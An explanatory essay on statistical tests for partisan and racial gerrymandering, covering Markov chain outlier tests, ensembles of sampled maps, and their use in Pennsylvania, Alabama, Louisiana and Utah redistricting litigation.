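A valid map had 18 connected districts without holes, populations that differed by less than 2%, and reasonably compact shapes. The researchers set the shape limits just loose enough to allow the enacted map. In one version, the districts' total perimeter could not exceed 125, and the enacted map's was 121.2. Pennsylvania's legislature therefore could not object, as North Carolina's could, that the sampled maps were tidier than anything it had promised to draw.

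The researchers used two statistics: the gap between the median and the mean of the Democratic vote shares in the 18 districts, and the variance of those shares, which rises when a map packs one party's voters together. They avoided counting seats because moving a single precinct rarely flips one, so the enacted map would have tied with long runs of the maps generated from it. The test is valid for any statistic, but not if the analyst tries several and reports the one that makes the map look worst, which is a good reason to prefer familiar statistics.

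Each run lasted 2⁴⁰ steps, or about 1.1 trillion. Even then, several districts had barely moved from their original positions, so the visited maps were far from a representative sample of the state's possible maps. Chikina and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore can't be used to estimate how many seats each party would win on a typical map.

### Why few maps can be fragile

Call a map an ε-outlier in a run if at most a fraction ε of the maps in the run, counting itself, are at least as biased as it is. The theorem requires a reversible chain, which means that in a run started from the stationary distribution, any sequence of maps is as likely as the same sequence backwards. The analyst must also fix the length of the run in advance. If the first map is a random draw from the stationary distribution, then

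probability that the first map is an ε-outlier ≤ √(2ε).

With ε = 10⁻⁸, the bound is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 7,000. So if only one map in 100 million is as biased as the enacted one, either the enacted map was not a random choice or something very unlikely happened. The theorem does not require the chain to mix, or even to be able to reach every valid map.

The proof is simplest for the case where the first map in a run of k steps is strictly the most biased. Let p be the probability of this for a randomly drawn first map. Because the chain is reversible, the steps before a map in the middle of a run behave like a second run leading away from it, independent of the steps after it. If a map has probability a of being strictly the most biased in a full run that starts from it, then it has probability at least a² of being more biased than all the maps on both sides. The average of a² over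 all maps is at least p², since the mean of squares is never less than the square of the mean. This is true at each of the k + 1 positions in the run, so the expected number of positions that are strictly the most biased is at least (k + 1)p². Only one position can be strictly the most biased, so (k + 1)p² ≤ 1, and p is at most 1/√(k + 1).

The general case works the same way. If we allow the first map up to ℓ rivals, a map in the middle can have ℓ on each side, and at most 2ℓ + 1 positions can meet that standard. The 2 in the formula comes from this bound.

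The bound can't be ε itself, as it would be for independent draws, and an example from Chikina and colleagues shows why. A walker on an enormous ring of numbered squares moves one square left or right on each toss of a coin. After 10,000 tosses, the chance that the starting square is still the lowest-numbered one visited is about 1/√(2π × 10,000), or 0.4%. For independent draws it would be 0.01%. The difference arises because random walks often drift to one side, which leaves the starting point at an extreme by chance alone.

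Related tests, some much older, get stronger bounds by not fixing the tested map at the end of a run. Howes (2023), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo Significance tests*, traces these tests to the statisticians Besag and Clifford in 1989. In one of their tests, the analyst picks a random number between 0 and k, runs the chain for that many steps from the map, and then uses the remaining steps for a second run from the same map. Together, the two runs form a single run of k steps with the map at a random position. At most a fraction ε of the positions can be ε-outliers, so the bound is ε.

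Chikina, Frieze and colleagues (2019) wanted a test that was easier to explain to a court than one using two runs of random length. In *Separating effect from significance in Markov chain tests*, they proved that two runs of k steps each give a bound of 2ε. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the bound is one in 50 million instead of one in 7,000.

### The evidence at the trial

In 2017, 18 Democratic voters, one from each district, challenged the 2011 map in state court. *Pennsylvania's Congressional districting is an outlier* (Pegden, 2017), an expert report written for them, gave the results of eight new runs under different rules. Some runs preserved every county that the 2011 map had kept whole, some left the state's one majority-Black district untouched, and two halved the population tolerance to 1%. Those two runs made about half a trillion successful changes each, and the others made about 1.1 trillion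 each. For the median–mean gap, ε ranged from 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁹, giving p-values between 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ and 5.1 × 10⁻⁵. In one run, the 2011 map was more biased than every other map the chain visited.

Pegden argued that political geography could not have produced these results. Geography can make a state's typical maps favour one party, as it does in Pennsylvania, but the theorem implies that it cannot make typical maps lose that bias as soon as someone changes them slightly.

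The political scientist Jowei Chen generated complete maps instead of making small changes to an existing one. Todd (2018), in the majority opinion in *League of Women Voters of PA v. Pennsylvania*, describes Chen's two sets of 500 plans. The first followed only traditional criteria, such as compactness and keeping counties and municipalities whole. The second also protected 17 incumbents, regardless of party. Chen used six statewide elections from 2008 and 2010 to classify each district as Republican or Democratic.

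| | 2011 map | First 500 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Counties split | 28 | 11 to 16 |
| Municipalities split | 68 | 40 to 58 |
| Republican districts (of 18) | 13 | at most 10 |
| Median–mean gap | 5.9 points | about 0 to 4 points |

Protecting incumbents did not explain the difference, since the second set also contained no plan with more than ten Republican districts. The majority-Black district did not explain it either. Of the 259 plans that had a district with at least as large a Black share of the voting-age population, none had 13 Republican districts.

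Chen testified that he was well over 99.9% certain that traditional criteria would never have led to a map with 13 Republican districts. Counting outcomes in 500 plans can't by itself support that figure, because if such maps made up 0.5% of the distribution, 500 independent draws would still miss all of them about 8% of the time. The fact that every plan fell at least three seats short of 13 is more persuasive.

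Wendy Tam Cho, a political scientist who testified for the legislature's leaders, argued that Chen's algorithm was not random enough to establish probabilities and that his samples were too small. In her report, she also said it was unclear how many of Pegden's trillion steps had produced valid maps, though Pegden explains in his report that the runs continued until a trillion changes had succeeded. Cho conceded that she had not examined either expert's code. The trial court rejected her criticisms of the algorithms but accepted that Pegden had made no allowance for municipal boundaries or for protecting incumbents.

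### What the Pennsylvania Supreme Court relied on

The state Supreme Court struck down the map in January 2018 under a clause of the Pennsylvania constitution that requires elections to be "free and equal". Three justices joined Todd's opinion, one agreed in part and two dissented, according to the Public Interest Law Center's *Pennsylvania Redistricting Lawsuit*. The state held its 2018 elections under a map the court itself adopted, according to the League of Women Voters.

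Under Todd's test, a map is unconstitutional if it subordinates compactness, contiguity, equal population and intact local boundaries to other aims, such as unfair partisan advantage. Challengers do not have to prove that the mapmakers did this intentionally. Todd called Chen's testimony perhaps the most compelling evidence, and she did not mention Pegden when she applied the test to the 2011 map.

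The reason is probably that the two experts had measured different things. Chen's plans showed that Pennsylvania could have had much more compact districts and far fewer split counties. Pegden had deliberately accepted the map's contorted shapes, so his runs could show that somebody had tuned the map but not that it neglected the traditional criteria. Such evidence would matter more against a map that respects those criteria and still dilutes one party's votes. Todd thought better software might make such maps possible and left open whether the constitution forbids them.

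### A local outlier can be ordinary overall

Pegden begins his report by calling the 2011 map "a gross outlier with respect to partisan bias" among all possible maps of the state. Cho and Rubinstein-Salzedo objected in *Understanding Significance Tests from a Non-Mixing Markov Chain for Partisan Gerrymandering Claims* (2019) that his test can't show this. An ε-outlier is extreme compared with the maps the chain visits, and those may be a small and unusual part of all possible maps.

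They demonstrated the problem with 25 precincts in Florida, few enough for a computer to list every map. There are 117,688 ways to divide the precincts into three connected districts, and 927 of these keep the district populations within 10% of the ideal. One chain of 10,000 steps visited 486 of the 927 maps. It could not reach the maps with the highest scores on the dataset's partisan measure, because no sequence of valid single-precinct moves leads to them from its starting map. A map with a score of 0.16 was at the top of the range this chain could reach, so the test would flag it as highly significant, even though its score was unremarkable among all 927 maps.

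The test can also make the opposite error and miss a biased map. A second chain spent all 10,000 steps moving back and forth between two maps that were cut off from the rest. Even if both had been among the most biased of the 927, neither would have stood out from the other, so the test would not have detected the bias.

Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (2019) replied in *Understanding Our Markov Chain Significance Test* that the examples only show that their test differs from the one their critics prefer, a point they had emphasised in the original paper. Cho and Rubinstein-Salzedo answered in *Rejoinder to "Understanding our Markov Chain Significance Test"* that they had no preference and did not dispute the mathematics. They wanted judges to understand exactly what the test measures before deciding whether it fits the law.

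So the dispute is mostly about what Pegden's sentence means. A map can be more biased than the maps around it without being very biased compared with all possible maps, just as the top of a small hill can be higher than its surroundings without being high for the country. The theorem guarantees that such maps are rare, but not that they are very biased. Pegden defines his claim correctly on the next page of his report, where he says that almost all other maps show less of this fragile kind of bias. But a judge who read only the summary would conclude that almost all other maps are less biased, and the critics were right to object to that. In Pennsylvania, Chen's plans provided the missing comparison with maps in general, because they were not drawn from the 2011 map's neighbours. The 2011 map's median–mean gap was well above the largest among the first 500 of Chen's plans.

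### How certain, how fragile and how biased

A tiny p-value doesn't mean that the bias is large, because the test uses only the ranking of the maps. Suppose the enacted map had a median–mean gap of 5.90 points and a trillion neighbouring maps all had gaps between 5.80 and 5.89. Then ε would be about 10⁻¹² and the p-value about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, even though the gaps differed by at most 0.1 points. Running the chain for longer can also lower the p-value without any change in the enacted map's bias. Once the chain stops finding maps at least as biased as the enacted one, quadrupling the number of steps halves the p-value.

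A court should therefore ask how far the bias falls as well as how reliably. Pegden reported that in his runs it fell by a factor of two or more. We learn much more about the harm to voters from that figure than from the tiny p-value, but he mentioned it only in passing, in a note about population limits.

The original test also runs together two questions: how unusual the map's fragility is, and how sure we can be of that. The 2019 paper by Chikina and colleagues separates them. Define a map's fragility as the probability that a run from it will find it to be an ε-outlier, and rank all valid maps by fragility. The analyst then makes m independent runs from the enacted map. If the map is not in the most fragile fraction α of all maps, the probability that it is an ε-outlier in every run is at most

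(2ε/α)^(m/2).

Suppose ten runs all find the map to be an outlier at ε = 10⁻⁸. For a map outside the most fragile millionth, the probability of this is at most 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. The analyst can therefore state how unusual the map is (one in a million) separately from how strong the evidence is, and more runs will strengthen the evidence. Under the original theorem, extra runs add little, because the hypothesis is that somebody drew the enacted map at random, and that draw happened only once. The improved version still ranks maps by fragility, so it doesn't measure how many votes or seats are at stake.

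### Choosing what counts as a small change

The mathematics isn't specific to maps, so the test would work for any decision that we can score and alter in small, reversible steps, even if it has far too many alternatives to sample properly. But the result depends on how we define the steps. The two isolated maps in Florida had only each other as neighbours because the chain moved one precinct at a time under a 10% population limit. With larger moves or a looser limit, they might have had many more neighbours. Pegden varied the rules for valid maps but always moved one small unit at a time.

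The test also detects tuning for fairness as readily as tuning for partisan advantage. Suppose a commission adjusted its boundaries until the median–mean gap was almost exactly zero. Random changes would nearly always make the gap larger, so an analyst who used closeness to zero as the statistic would find the map to be an extreme outlier.

A mapmaker who expects the test could look for a map that keeps the party's advantage under small changes. That map would be no worse than its neighbours, so it would pass the test. Massachusetts in 2000 is the extreme case, though nobody designed it. No possible map had a Republican district, so every map would tie with all its neighbours on seats and no map could fail the test.

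## Alabama and Louisiana: who decides what a neutral map is

No federal law entitles a party to seats, so Massachusetts Republicans had no legal complaint in 2000, when every possible map would have left them without a seat. Racial minorities do have legal protection against maps that weaken their votes. To enforce it, a court needs some idea of how much influence those votes would have had on a fair map.

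Latino voters in Aurora, Illinois, sued their city to get three council wards in which they could expect to elect candidates of their choice. Latinos made up 32.6% of the residents but 16.3% of the citizens old enough to vote, and only one of the ten wards reliably elected Latino candidates. The plaintiffs said the city's map diluted their votes, meaning that it divided voters among the wards in a way that made Latino votes count for less. Frank Easterbrook, then chief judge of the federal appeals court in Chicago, asked "Diluted relative to what benchmark?" in *Gonzalez v. City of Aurora* (2008).

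Easterbrook suggested comparing the city's map with the results of a race-neutral process that draws compact districts. He rejected using the most influence that Latinos could possibly have as the benchmark, because a city can't maximise every group's influence at once. He also rejected proportional representation, which the law expressly does not guarantee. Suppose software drew 1,000 maps of Aurora without racial data. If 90% of them resembled the city's map, the city had not diluted Latino votes. If at least half contained three wards that Latinos could win, a court might sensibly conclude that it had. The plaintiffs had offered no such evidence, and they lost.

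A result between those two cases, such as three winnable wards in 30% of the maps, would have left a judge without guidance. Easterbrook also imagined software that started the first district in a different place each time. Such software would sample maps from a distribution that nobody had chosen.

### A law with no baseline

Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 bans racial discrimination in voting nationwide. Justice Elena Kagan traces its history in her dissent from *Louisiana v. Callais*, the April 2026 Supreme Court decision that rewrote the test for violations. In 1980 the Court held that challengers had to prove that officials meant to discriminate. Congress reversed that two years later by banning any practice that results in denying or weakening people's votes because of their race, whatever its purpose. Under the amended law, a map is illegal if it gives a racial group "less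 opportunity than other members of the electorate" to elect the candidates it prefers. The same provision adds that no group has a right to seats in proportion to its population.

In *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986) the Court turned these words into a test. Challengers had to show that the minority was numerous and compact enough to form a majority in a reasonably shaped district, that its members voted together, and that the white majority voted as a bloc and usually defeated the minority's preferred candidates. A judge then weighed the local circumstances, including any history of discrimination. To meet the first condition, challengers drew an example map with one more majority-minority district than the state had provided. Nobody had to work out how many such districts a neutral mapmaker would have produced.

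### Sampling maps without racial data

In *The Race-Blind Future of Voting Rights*, Jowei Chen and Nicholas Stephanopoulos tried Easterbrook's experiment on the state House maps of 19 states. Chen's sampled plans had helped overturn Pennsylvania's 2011 map, and Stephanopoulos was one of the inventors of the efficiency gap. They counted the minority opportunity districts in each map. A district qualified if minority voters' preferred candidate in the 2012 presidential election, normally Barack Obama, carried it and received more votes there from minority voters than from white voters.

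They called the median count in each ensemble the race-blind baseline. Alabama's real map had 27 Black opportunity districts, four above the baseline, and Illinois's had 21, two above. Florida's had seven Hispanic opportunity districts, three below. Most of the maps exceeded their baselines, so a court that adopted this standard would usually have found that states were already doing more than the law required. Republicans would gain in the southern states where the standard would matter most.

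Chen and Stephanopoulos wanted to work out what would happen if the Supreme Court adopted the baseline, but they did not recommend it. In their abstract, posted on Election Law Blog, they observe that conservative advocates had quickly embraced Easterbrook's idea.

The mathematician Moon Duchin, whose research group developed ReCom, and the legal scholar Douglas Spencer published a long critique, *Models, Race, and the Law* (2021), in the same journal's online forum. They object first to treating the median as the right answer. If one coin gives 504 heads in 1,000 tosses and another gives 508, we have no reason to think the first coin is fairer. Even a fair coin gives exactly 500 heads only about 2.5% of the time. An ensemble can show that a map lies far outside the normal range, but it gives no reason to prefer the middle of the range to a result one or two seats away.

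Their second objection is that the number of opportunity districts is itself uncertain. Ballots are secret, so nobody knows how many of Obama's votes in a precinct came from Black voters. Analysts estimate this with ecological inference, a family of statistical methods that compares the racial make-up of many precincts with their election results. Duchin and Spencer varied four settings:

- whether to make the estimates county by county or for the whole state;
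- whether to count all adults or only adult citizens;
- whether to estimate turnout and candidate choice separately or together;
- how to treat precincts that recorded more votes than they had adult residents.

With the definition of an opportunity district unchanged, the number in the actual 150-seat Texas House map ranged from 34 to 51.

Chen and Stephanopoulos's method gave steadier results than that range suggests. They had reported 46 districts, and Duchin and Spencer got 44 or 45 when they imitated the method. The count of 34 came from a combination of settings that Chen and Stephanopoulos had not used. The count of 51 came from the settings that Duchin and Spencer prefer, and it matches their own tally of seats that had really given minority voters an opportunity. But a reasonable disagreement of five districts is too large when a map can be judged underrepresentative for falling one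 district short of the baseline. Chen and Stephanopoulos had argued that any quirk in the estimates would affect the real map and the sampled maps alike. In Texas, though, some settings changed the real map's count without changing the ensemble's to match, so the errors did not cancel. Chen and Stephanopoulos do not seem to have published a reply.

### Alabama's benchmark and the "contest of computers"

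The choice of statistic matters even more for Congress, where states have fewer and larger districts. Duchin and Spencer drew two million race-blind maps for each set of congressional and state legislative districts they studied, 114 million in all. None had majority-Black districts in proportion to the state's Black population. In Alabama, Louisiana, Mississippi and South Carolina, where more than a quarter of the people are Black, the median map had no majority-Black congressional districts, and only six of Louisiana's two million congressional maps had any.

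Alabama asked the Supreme Court to adopt a benchmark of this kind in *Allen v. Milligan* (2023). One of the seven districts in its 2021 map had a Black majority, and the challengers wanted a second district that Black voters could win. Alabama proposed that courts sample a very large number of maps drawn without racial data and use the median or average number of majority-minority districts as the benchmark. Since that benchmark was about zero, the state's single majority-Black district would have been more than enough.

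The Court refused, mainly because Section 2 concerned a map's effects rather than the mapmaker's intentions. A race-blind ensemble can indicate whether race is needed to explain a map. But under the law as the Court then read it, a state whose map left minority voters with less opportunity could violate Section 2 even if race did not explain any of the map's lines.

The justices were also wary of the mathematics. They said that two million maps were not many when the possible maps number in the "trillion trillions", and that Section 2 could not require judges to referee "a contest of computers". George Ford and Lawrence Spiwak of the Phoenix Center, a Washington policy centre, answer the point about numbers in *Redistricting After Callais* (2026). They explain that the precision of an estimate depends on how many maps the analyst draws, not on what fraction of all maps they represent. A poll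 of 1,000 people can describe a nation of millions for the same reason.

They are right, as long as the sample is representative and its maps are not near-copies of one another, a problem Tapp and colleagues found with one slow sampler. But the Court also complained that nobody could tell "where the finish line is", and a larger sample wouldn't solve that problem. Ford and Spiwak themselves say the real limitation is the choice of neutral rules.

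### How party became one of the neutral rules

In the next two cases, the challengers accused states of sorting voters by race, which is a different claim from vote dilution. It arises under the Fourteenth Amendment and requires proof of the state's purpose. Southern legislatures could often reply that they had moved Black voters because those voters were Democrats. In *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024), the Supreme Court held that challengers had to "disentangle race from politics", and said that anyone with a strong case had every incentive to produce an alternative map that met the state's political aims. In *Abbott v. LULAC* (2025), a Texas case, the Court treated the lack of such a map as nearly fatal to the claim.

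*Callais* extended this demand to Section 2. Louisiana is about one-third Black, and its 2022 congressional map had one majority-Black district out of six. A federal judge decided that the map probably violated Section 2, so the legislature drew a new map with a second majority-Black district. Opponents then challenged the new map as a racial gerrymander. A state may sometimes use race in drawing districts if Section 2 requires it, so the case depended on what Section 2 requires. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that Section 2 had not required the second district, and struck down the new map.

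Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, started from the statute's comparison between minority voters and "other members of the electorate". He asked what chance a randomly chosen voter has of electing a preferred candidate. That depends on who else lives in the district, and therefore on the criteria the state used to draw it. Alito imagined these criteria as the settings of an algorithm. They might include equal populations, whole counties, compact shapes, safety for incumbents and better prospects for one party. The Supreme Court concluded that a voter's opportunity is "whatever opportunity results from the application of the State's combination of permissible criteria", and that minority voters are entitled to no more than that.

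This resembles Easterbrook's benchmark, except that Alito lets the state supply the rules, including rules that favour a party, whereas Easterbrook's imaginary software used only census data and compactness. A challenger's example map must now meet all of the state's lawful aims at least as well as the state's own map, without using race. Evidence that Black and white voters support different candidates must also account for party, so showing that one group votes Democratic and the other Republican is no longer enough.

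Louisiana's challengers failed these tests. Their preferred map would have moved Representative Julia Letlow, a Republican whom the legislature wanted to protect, into a district with more than twice as many registered Democrats as Republicans.

Alito's argument is strongest as a claim about causes. If Black Democrats and white Democrats in a district lose for the same reason, a map that disadvantages both doesn't show that anyone treated Black voters differently because of race. *Rucho* barred federal courts from hearing complaints about partisan gerrymandering, so litigants have a motive to present a partisan complaint as a racial one. An example map drawn using race shows only that the state could have created another majority-Black district. Alito denied that challengers must now prove intent, but they need evidence that supports a "strong inference" of it. He gave the example of a state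 whose own algorithm produces many maps with majority-minority districts, but that has no legitimate reason to reject them all.

### The circle and the six slices

Kagan's dissent begins with an imaginary state of six districts. One is a round county that is 90% Black, and the five around it are 90% white. Black residents mostly vote for Democrats and white residents for Republicans. The legislature cuts the round county into six pie slices and puts one in each of six new districts. If the districts have equal populations and everyone is either Black or white, every new district is about 23% Black ((90 + 5 × 10) ÷ 6 = 23.3), so Black voters, who used to elect one representative, now elect none.

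Before *Callais* this was the textbook violation of Section 2, and a picture of the old district would have satisfied the first step of *Gingles*. Under *Callais*, if the state says it wanted six safe Republican seats, the challengers' map must have six too. Any map that restores the circle would elect a Democrat, so it doesn't qualify. Kagan calls this an "automatic political-gerrymandering defense".

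Kagan's main legal argument was that Congress had already considered and rejected such a test. The 1982 amendment replaced a rule about motives with one about results because legislatures could nearly always find a nonracial reason for what they did. She argued that reading "less opportunity" to mean less than the state's own criteria produce brings back the rule about motives. Alito replied that the constitutional amendment behind the Act forbids only intentional discrimination, and that Section 2 has to stay close to that ban. Kagan answered that the Court had long allowed Congress to forbid discriminatory effects to prevent discrimination that is hard to prove.

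Kagan also argued that Alabama's rejected benchmark and the new test rest on the same mistake, since each excuses a map that something other than race can explain. They do share that logic, but they would give different results for her example of a round county cut into six slices. Alabama's benchmark left party out. If the neutral rules favoured compact districts and whole counties, many sampled maps would keep the county together, and the six slices would probably be an outlier. The new test accepts the slices because it counts the desire for six Republican seats as one of the rules.

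### Alabama's map, drawn 100,000 times

On 2 June 2026, a few weeks after *Callais*, the Supreme Court let Alabama abandon a congressional map that a lower court had imposed and use one the legislature had drawn in 2023. Ford and Spiwak compared these two maps and the original 2021 map with 100,000 maps drawn without racial or party data. They required connected and compact districts, few split counties, and populations within 1% of the ideal. They left out the preservation of old districts, because Alabama had drawn some of those with race in mind, and the protection of incumbents.

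Only two of the 100,000 maps had a majority-Black district, and none had two. Even with the threshold lowered to 47% of the voting-age population, close to the Black share in the court's second district, only 0.069% of the maps had one district that met it.

Ford and Spiwak compared the disputed maps with the sampled ones by looking at the two districts with the largest Black populations. One statistic measures how far the two districts' combined Black share exceeds that in a typical sampled map. They read a high value as a sign that the mapmaker built up Black districts. The other measures whether the gap between the two districts' Black shares is unusually wide, which they read as a sign of packing and cracking. They treated the most extreme 2% of sampled maps as outliers.

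| Map | Black share of voting-age population in the two districts | Position among the sampled maps |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature's 2021 map | 54.1%, 29.1% | Unusually high total and unusually wide gap |
| Court-ordered map | 50.7%, 47.3% | Unusually high total |
| Legislature's 2023 map | 50.7%, 39.9% | Unusually high total |
| A sampled map with no Democratic seat | 37.5%, 32.7% | Near the middle |

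Ford and Spiwak conclude that all three official maps show signs of race-conscious drawing that favoured Black voters in at least one respect. This is plausible but, as they acknowledge, unsurprising, because all three maps predate *Callais*. Their suggestion that even the 2023 map now looks unconstitutional is much weaker. The Supreme Court had just allowed Alabama to use that map. Ford and Spiwak also report that Section 2 can no longer justify the use of race, but the Court said in *Callais* that it still can when properly read. And their ensemble omits the state's political aims, so it is closer to the benchmark the Court rejected in 2023 than to the one it adopted in 2026.

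Their measure of dilution also assumes an answer to the disputed question, because it compares the gap between two districts with the usual gap in race-blind maps. If race-blind maps usually have a similar gap, a map in which Black voters can't elect anybody counts as undiluted.

Based on an average of recent statewide elections, Democrats won one seat in 71.1% of the sampled maps, two in 4.2% and none in 24.7%. After Ford and Spiwak discarded the maps that were outliers on race, Republicans swept 24.2% of the remaining maps. A small swing would undo some of these sweeps. In the example in the table, a district around Birmingham is 49% Democratic. Ford and Spiwak say that Republicans could sweep the state using neutral maps instead of blatant gerrymandering, but a legislature that picks one of these maps because it produces a sweep is still choosing for partisan reasons.

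### Two districts or thirteen

The political scientist Kosuke Imai and three colleagues estimated the national effects of *Callais* in June. *Weakening the Voting Rights Act reduces minority representation and electoral competition* (Kenny, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two nationwide sets of nonpartisan congressional maps. Both sets followed each state's ordinary rules, but only one also followed the Voting Rights Act as courts had understood it before *Callais*. Removing the Act's requirements reduced the number of minority opportunity districts nationwide by about 1.9 and gave Republicans about 1.1 more seats, with considerable uncertainty.

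They then searched for maps that gave the party controlling each state as many safe seats as possible. The program made small changes to a map in short bursts and started each new burst from the best map it had found. A seat counted as safe if the party won at least 53% of the two-party vote there in the 2024 presidential election. With both parties gerrymandering everywhere they could, minority voters had about 13.1 fewer opportunity districts than under race-blind nonpartisan maps, and 15.0 fewer than they have now. The number of competitive seats fell by 24.

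These are estimates of what determined mapmakers could do, and many will do less. Kenny and colleagues point out that Indiana and South Carolina have held back from further gerrymandering, and that several Democratic states would have to get around independent commissions or amend their constitutions. The size of the loss also depends on the definition of an opportunity district. The main text describes one as a district where minority voters' preferred party generally wins and most of that party's voters belong to minorities. A table in the appendix instead counts every Democratic-leaning district whose voting-age population is more than 35% minority. By that definition, the total falls only from 146 in 2024 to 137.

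Even so, the effect on minority representation depends heavily on whether the neutral rules include party. On these estimates, a national standard that ignored both race and party would have reduced minority representation slightly, while a standard that ignores race but accepts partisan aims permits a loss several times as large.

The smaller figure also bears on Duchin and Spencer's earlier warning that race-blind districting would devastate minority representation however it was done. Kenny and colleagues find a modest national effect, partly because they don't require a district to have a Black majority. Likewise, when Duchin and Spencer lowered their threshold from 50% Black to 40%, race-blind maps often had more such districts than the real maps did. But the median number of such congressional districts was still zero in Alabama, Louisiana and South Carolina. Kenny and colleagues also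 find that Black voters lose from race-blind maps in Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi. Gains in states such as Michigan and California, where race-blind maps sometimes create districts that several minorities can win together, offset those losses in the national total but do little for Black voters in the states where they lose.

### What a race-blind map inherits

Even when an algorithm uses no racial data, the maps it draws depend on where Black and white residents live. If Alabama's Black residents, who are about 26.5% of the population, were spread evenly across the state, they would be a minority in every possible district. If they all lived in one corner, almost any compact map would give them a majority in one or two districts. In reality, many live in Birmingham, Montgomery, Mobile and the rural Black Belt. These places are too far apart for compact districts to join them easily,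 so race-blind maps almost never contain a majority-Black district.

Easterbrook thought it reasonable to accept such patterns. He described dilution as interfering with "the normal effects of the choices" that city residents had made about where to live. Duchin and Spencer argue that the word "choices" conceals too much, because discriminatory policies helped determine where Black and Latino Americans could live. A sampler keeps every household in place and varies only the district lines. It can therefore measure the effect of the mapmaker's lines, but it includes the effects of earlier governments' actions on neighbourhoods in the neutral baseline.

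But segregation doesn't always reduce minority representation. Kenny and colleagues found that many opportunity districts survive in race-blind maps because minority voters live close together in cities. A group that had suffered the same discrimination but lived in scattered rural towns would do much worse. Past settlement therefore affects race-blind maps in a rather arbitrary way, which may help or harm the people who were discriminated against.

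If race were added to the neutral rules, someone would have to decide how many opportunity districts to aim for, so the answer would not be neutral. That target would be a stated objective, open to the usual arguments about proportionality. Before *Callais*, courts avoided setting a number by asking whether a reasonable extra district was possible and whether local conditions justified it. According to Duchin and Spencer, proportionality worked in practice as a ceiling on what minorities could obtain.

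### What the new test can still detect

A little arithmetic shows the effect of putting a party's aims into the yardstick. Suppose that a state has *n* districts and wants Republicans to win at least *T* of them. If minority voters there prefer Democrats, they can elect their candidates only in districts that Democrats win. Let *R* be the number of districts in which they do so. Every map that meets the state's aim then satisfies

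R ≤ n − T.

Louisiana has six districts. If the legislature wants five Republicans, no example map can include more than one district where minority voters can elect their candidate, which is the number in the 2022 map. If the legislature wanted all six seats, the limit would be zero. Kagan warned that Louisiana could then break up its remaining majority-Black district, which has existed since 1983, and the challengers would have no qualifying map to put forward.

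Some challengers might still be able to meet the test. Suppose Democrats win three districts in a state, and white Democrats choose the nominee in all of them. Challengers might find a map with the same party balance in which Black voters choose one of the three nominees. This would be good evidence that party did not explain the lines. Alito had such cases in mind when he pointed to *Gingles* itself, in which Black and white Democrats had supported different candidates. But the state could answer that it also wanted to protect a particular incumbent, preserve the core of an old district or keep a seat competitive. Each additional aim removes maps from the comparison, and a detailed enough list would leave only the map the state had adopted.

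Bernstein and Walch recommended restricting an ensemble to maps that achieve a mapmaker's innocent aim, to see whether the mapmaker's own map is still unusual among them. *Callais* applies the same technique with partisan advantage as the innocent aim. This is the right comparison for testing whether race influenced the lines beyond its connection with party, although it has little power where race and party nearly coincide, as in Alabama, where Ford and Spiwak put the correlation between the Democratic vote and the Black share of adults at 0.94. If the question is whether the map left Black voters with less opportunity, the restriction removes the alternatives in which they would have had more.

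*Callais* also reverses states' incentive to hide partisan aims. A criterion like North Carolina's "Partisan Advantage" would help a state, because challengers' maps would have to meet it too.

An analyst can at least show the effect of the state's partisan target by reporting two comparisons, one with the target and one without it. The difference between them shows how much opportunity minority voters lose to the target, though it doesn't make the loss unlawful. A court could also refuse to consider aims that the state had not recorded before it drew the map. That would stop lawyers from inventing a purpose afterwards, but it would not have protected the majority-minority district in Memphis. Tennessee's lawmakers broke it up after *Callais* and, according to Kenny and colleagues, openly cited partisan objectives.

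## Utah: when the test is written into law

In the earlier cases, judges had to decide how to interpret a statistical comparison after a legislature had drawn its map. Utah's legislature tried to settle that by statute. On 6 October 2025, it prescribed three tests for congressional maps, each with a pass mark, and adopted a new map. A judge blocked both the tests and the map five weeks later.

Utah has four House seats. Democrats get about a third of the vote in statewide elections, and many of their voters live in northern Salt Lake County. In 2018 the state's voters approved Proposition 4, which ranks the criteria that mapmakers must follow: equal population, then keeping cities and counties whole, then compactness and several others. The law also bans maps that "purposefully or unduly" favour a party, and requires the legislature to check for this with the best available statistical methods,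 "including measures of partisan symmetry". The legislature repealed Proposition 4 in 2020, and the next year it adopted a map that split Salt Lake County among all four districts. In August 2025 Judge Dianna Gibson restored Proposition 4 and ordered a new map.

### Three tests, each with a pass mark

The law containing the tests was the Utah State Legislature's *Redistricting Standards* (2025), better known as Senate Bill 1011.

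- The partisan bias test starts from the parties' average votes in recent statewide elections. An analyst adds the same number of points to the weaker party's share in every district until the statewide vote is tied. With four seats, the map passes only if each party would then win exactly two.
- The mean–median test compares a party's statewide share with its share in the median district. The map fails if they differ by more than two percentage points.
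- The ensemble test requires at least 4,000 sampled maps. The analyst ranks each map's districts from a party's worst to its best, finds the average share at each rank, and measures how far the proposed map departs from those averages.

If a party's share in the district of rank i is vᵢ, the ensemble's average at that rank is mᵢ, and there are n districts, the map's "ranked marginal deviation" is

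√{[(v₁ − m₁)² + … + (vₙ − mₙ)²] ÷ n}.

A map fails if its deviation is larger than that of 95% of the sampled maps. The analyst then "culls" the ensemble by discarding every sampled map that fails the partisan bias test, and repeats the comparison. The formula squares the differences, so the score measures how unusual a map is but not which party benefits.

Judges reviewing a map for partisan favouritism would have had to base their decision on these three results.

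### How a symmetry test can mislead

If Democrats have 35% of the vote in a state with four districts of equal turnout, the partisan bias test adds 15 points to their share in every district.

| | Democratic share in each district | After adding 15 points | Real Democratic seats | Seats in a tied election | Median share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map that keeps the city whole | 56, 28, 28, 28 | 71, 43, 43, 43 | 1 | 1 | 28 |
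| Map that splits the city | 44, 36, 34, 26 | 59, 51, 49, 41 | 0 | 2 | 35 |

Both symmetry tests give a perfect score to the map with no Democratic seats and fail the map with one, scoring it as biased against Democrats.

If V is a party's statewide vote share and s is its share in some district, the party wins that district in the imaginary tie when s + (0.5 − V) > 0.5, which simplifies to s > V. So the test counts the districts where the party does better than its statewide average. In a closely divided state, those are roughly the districts it wins. But a party with 35% of the statewide vote can do well above that average in a district that is still a safe seat for the other side.

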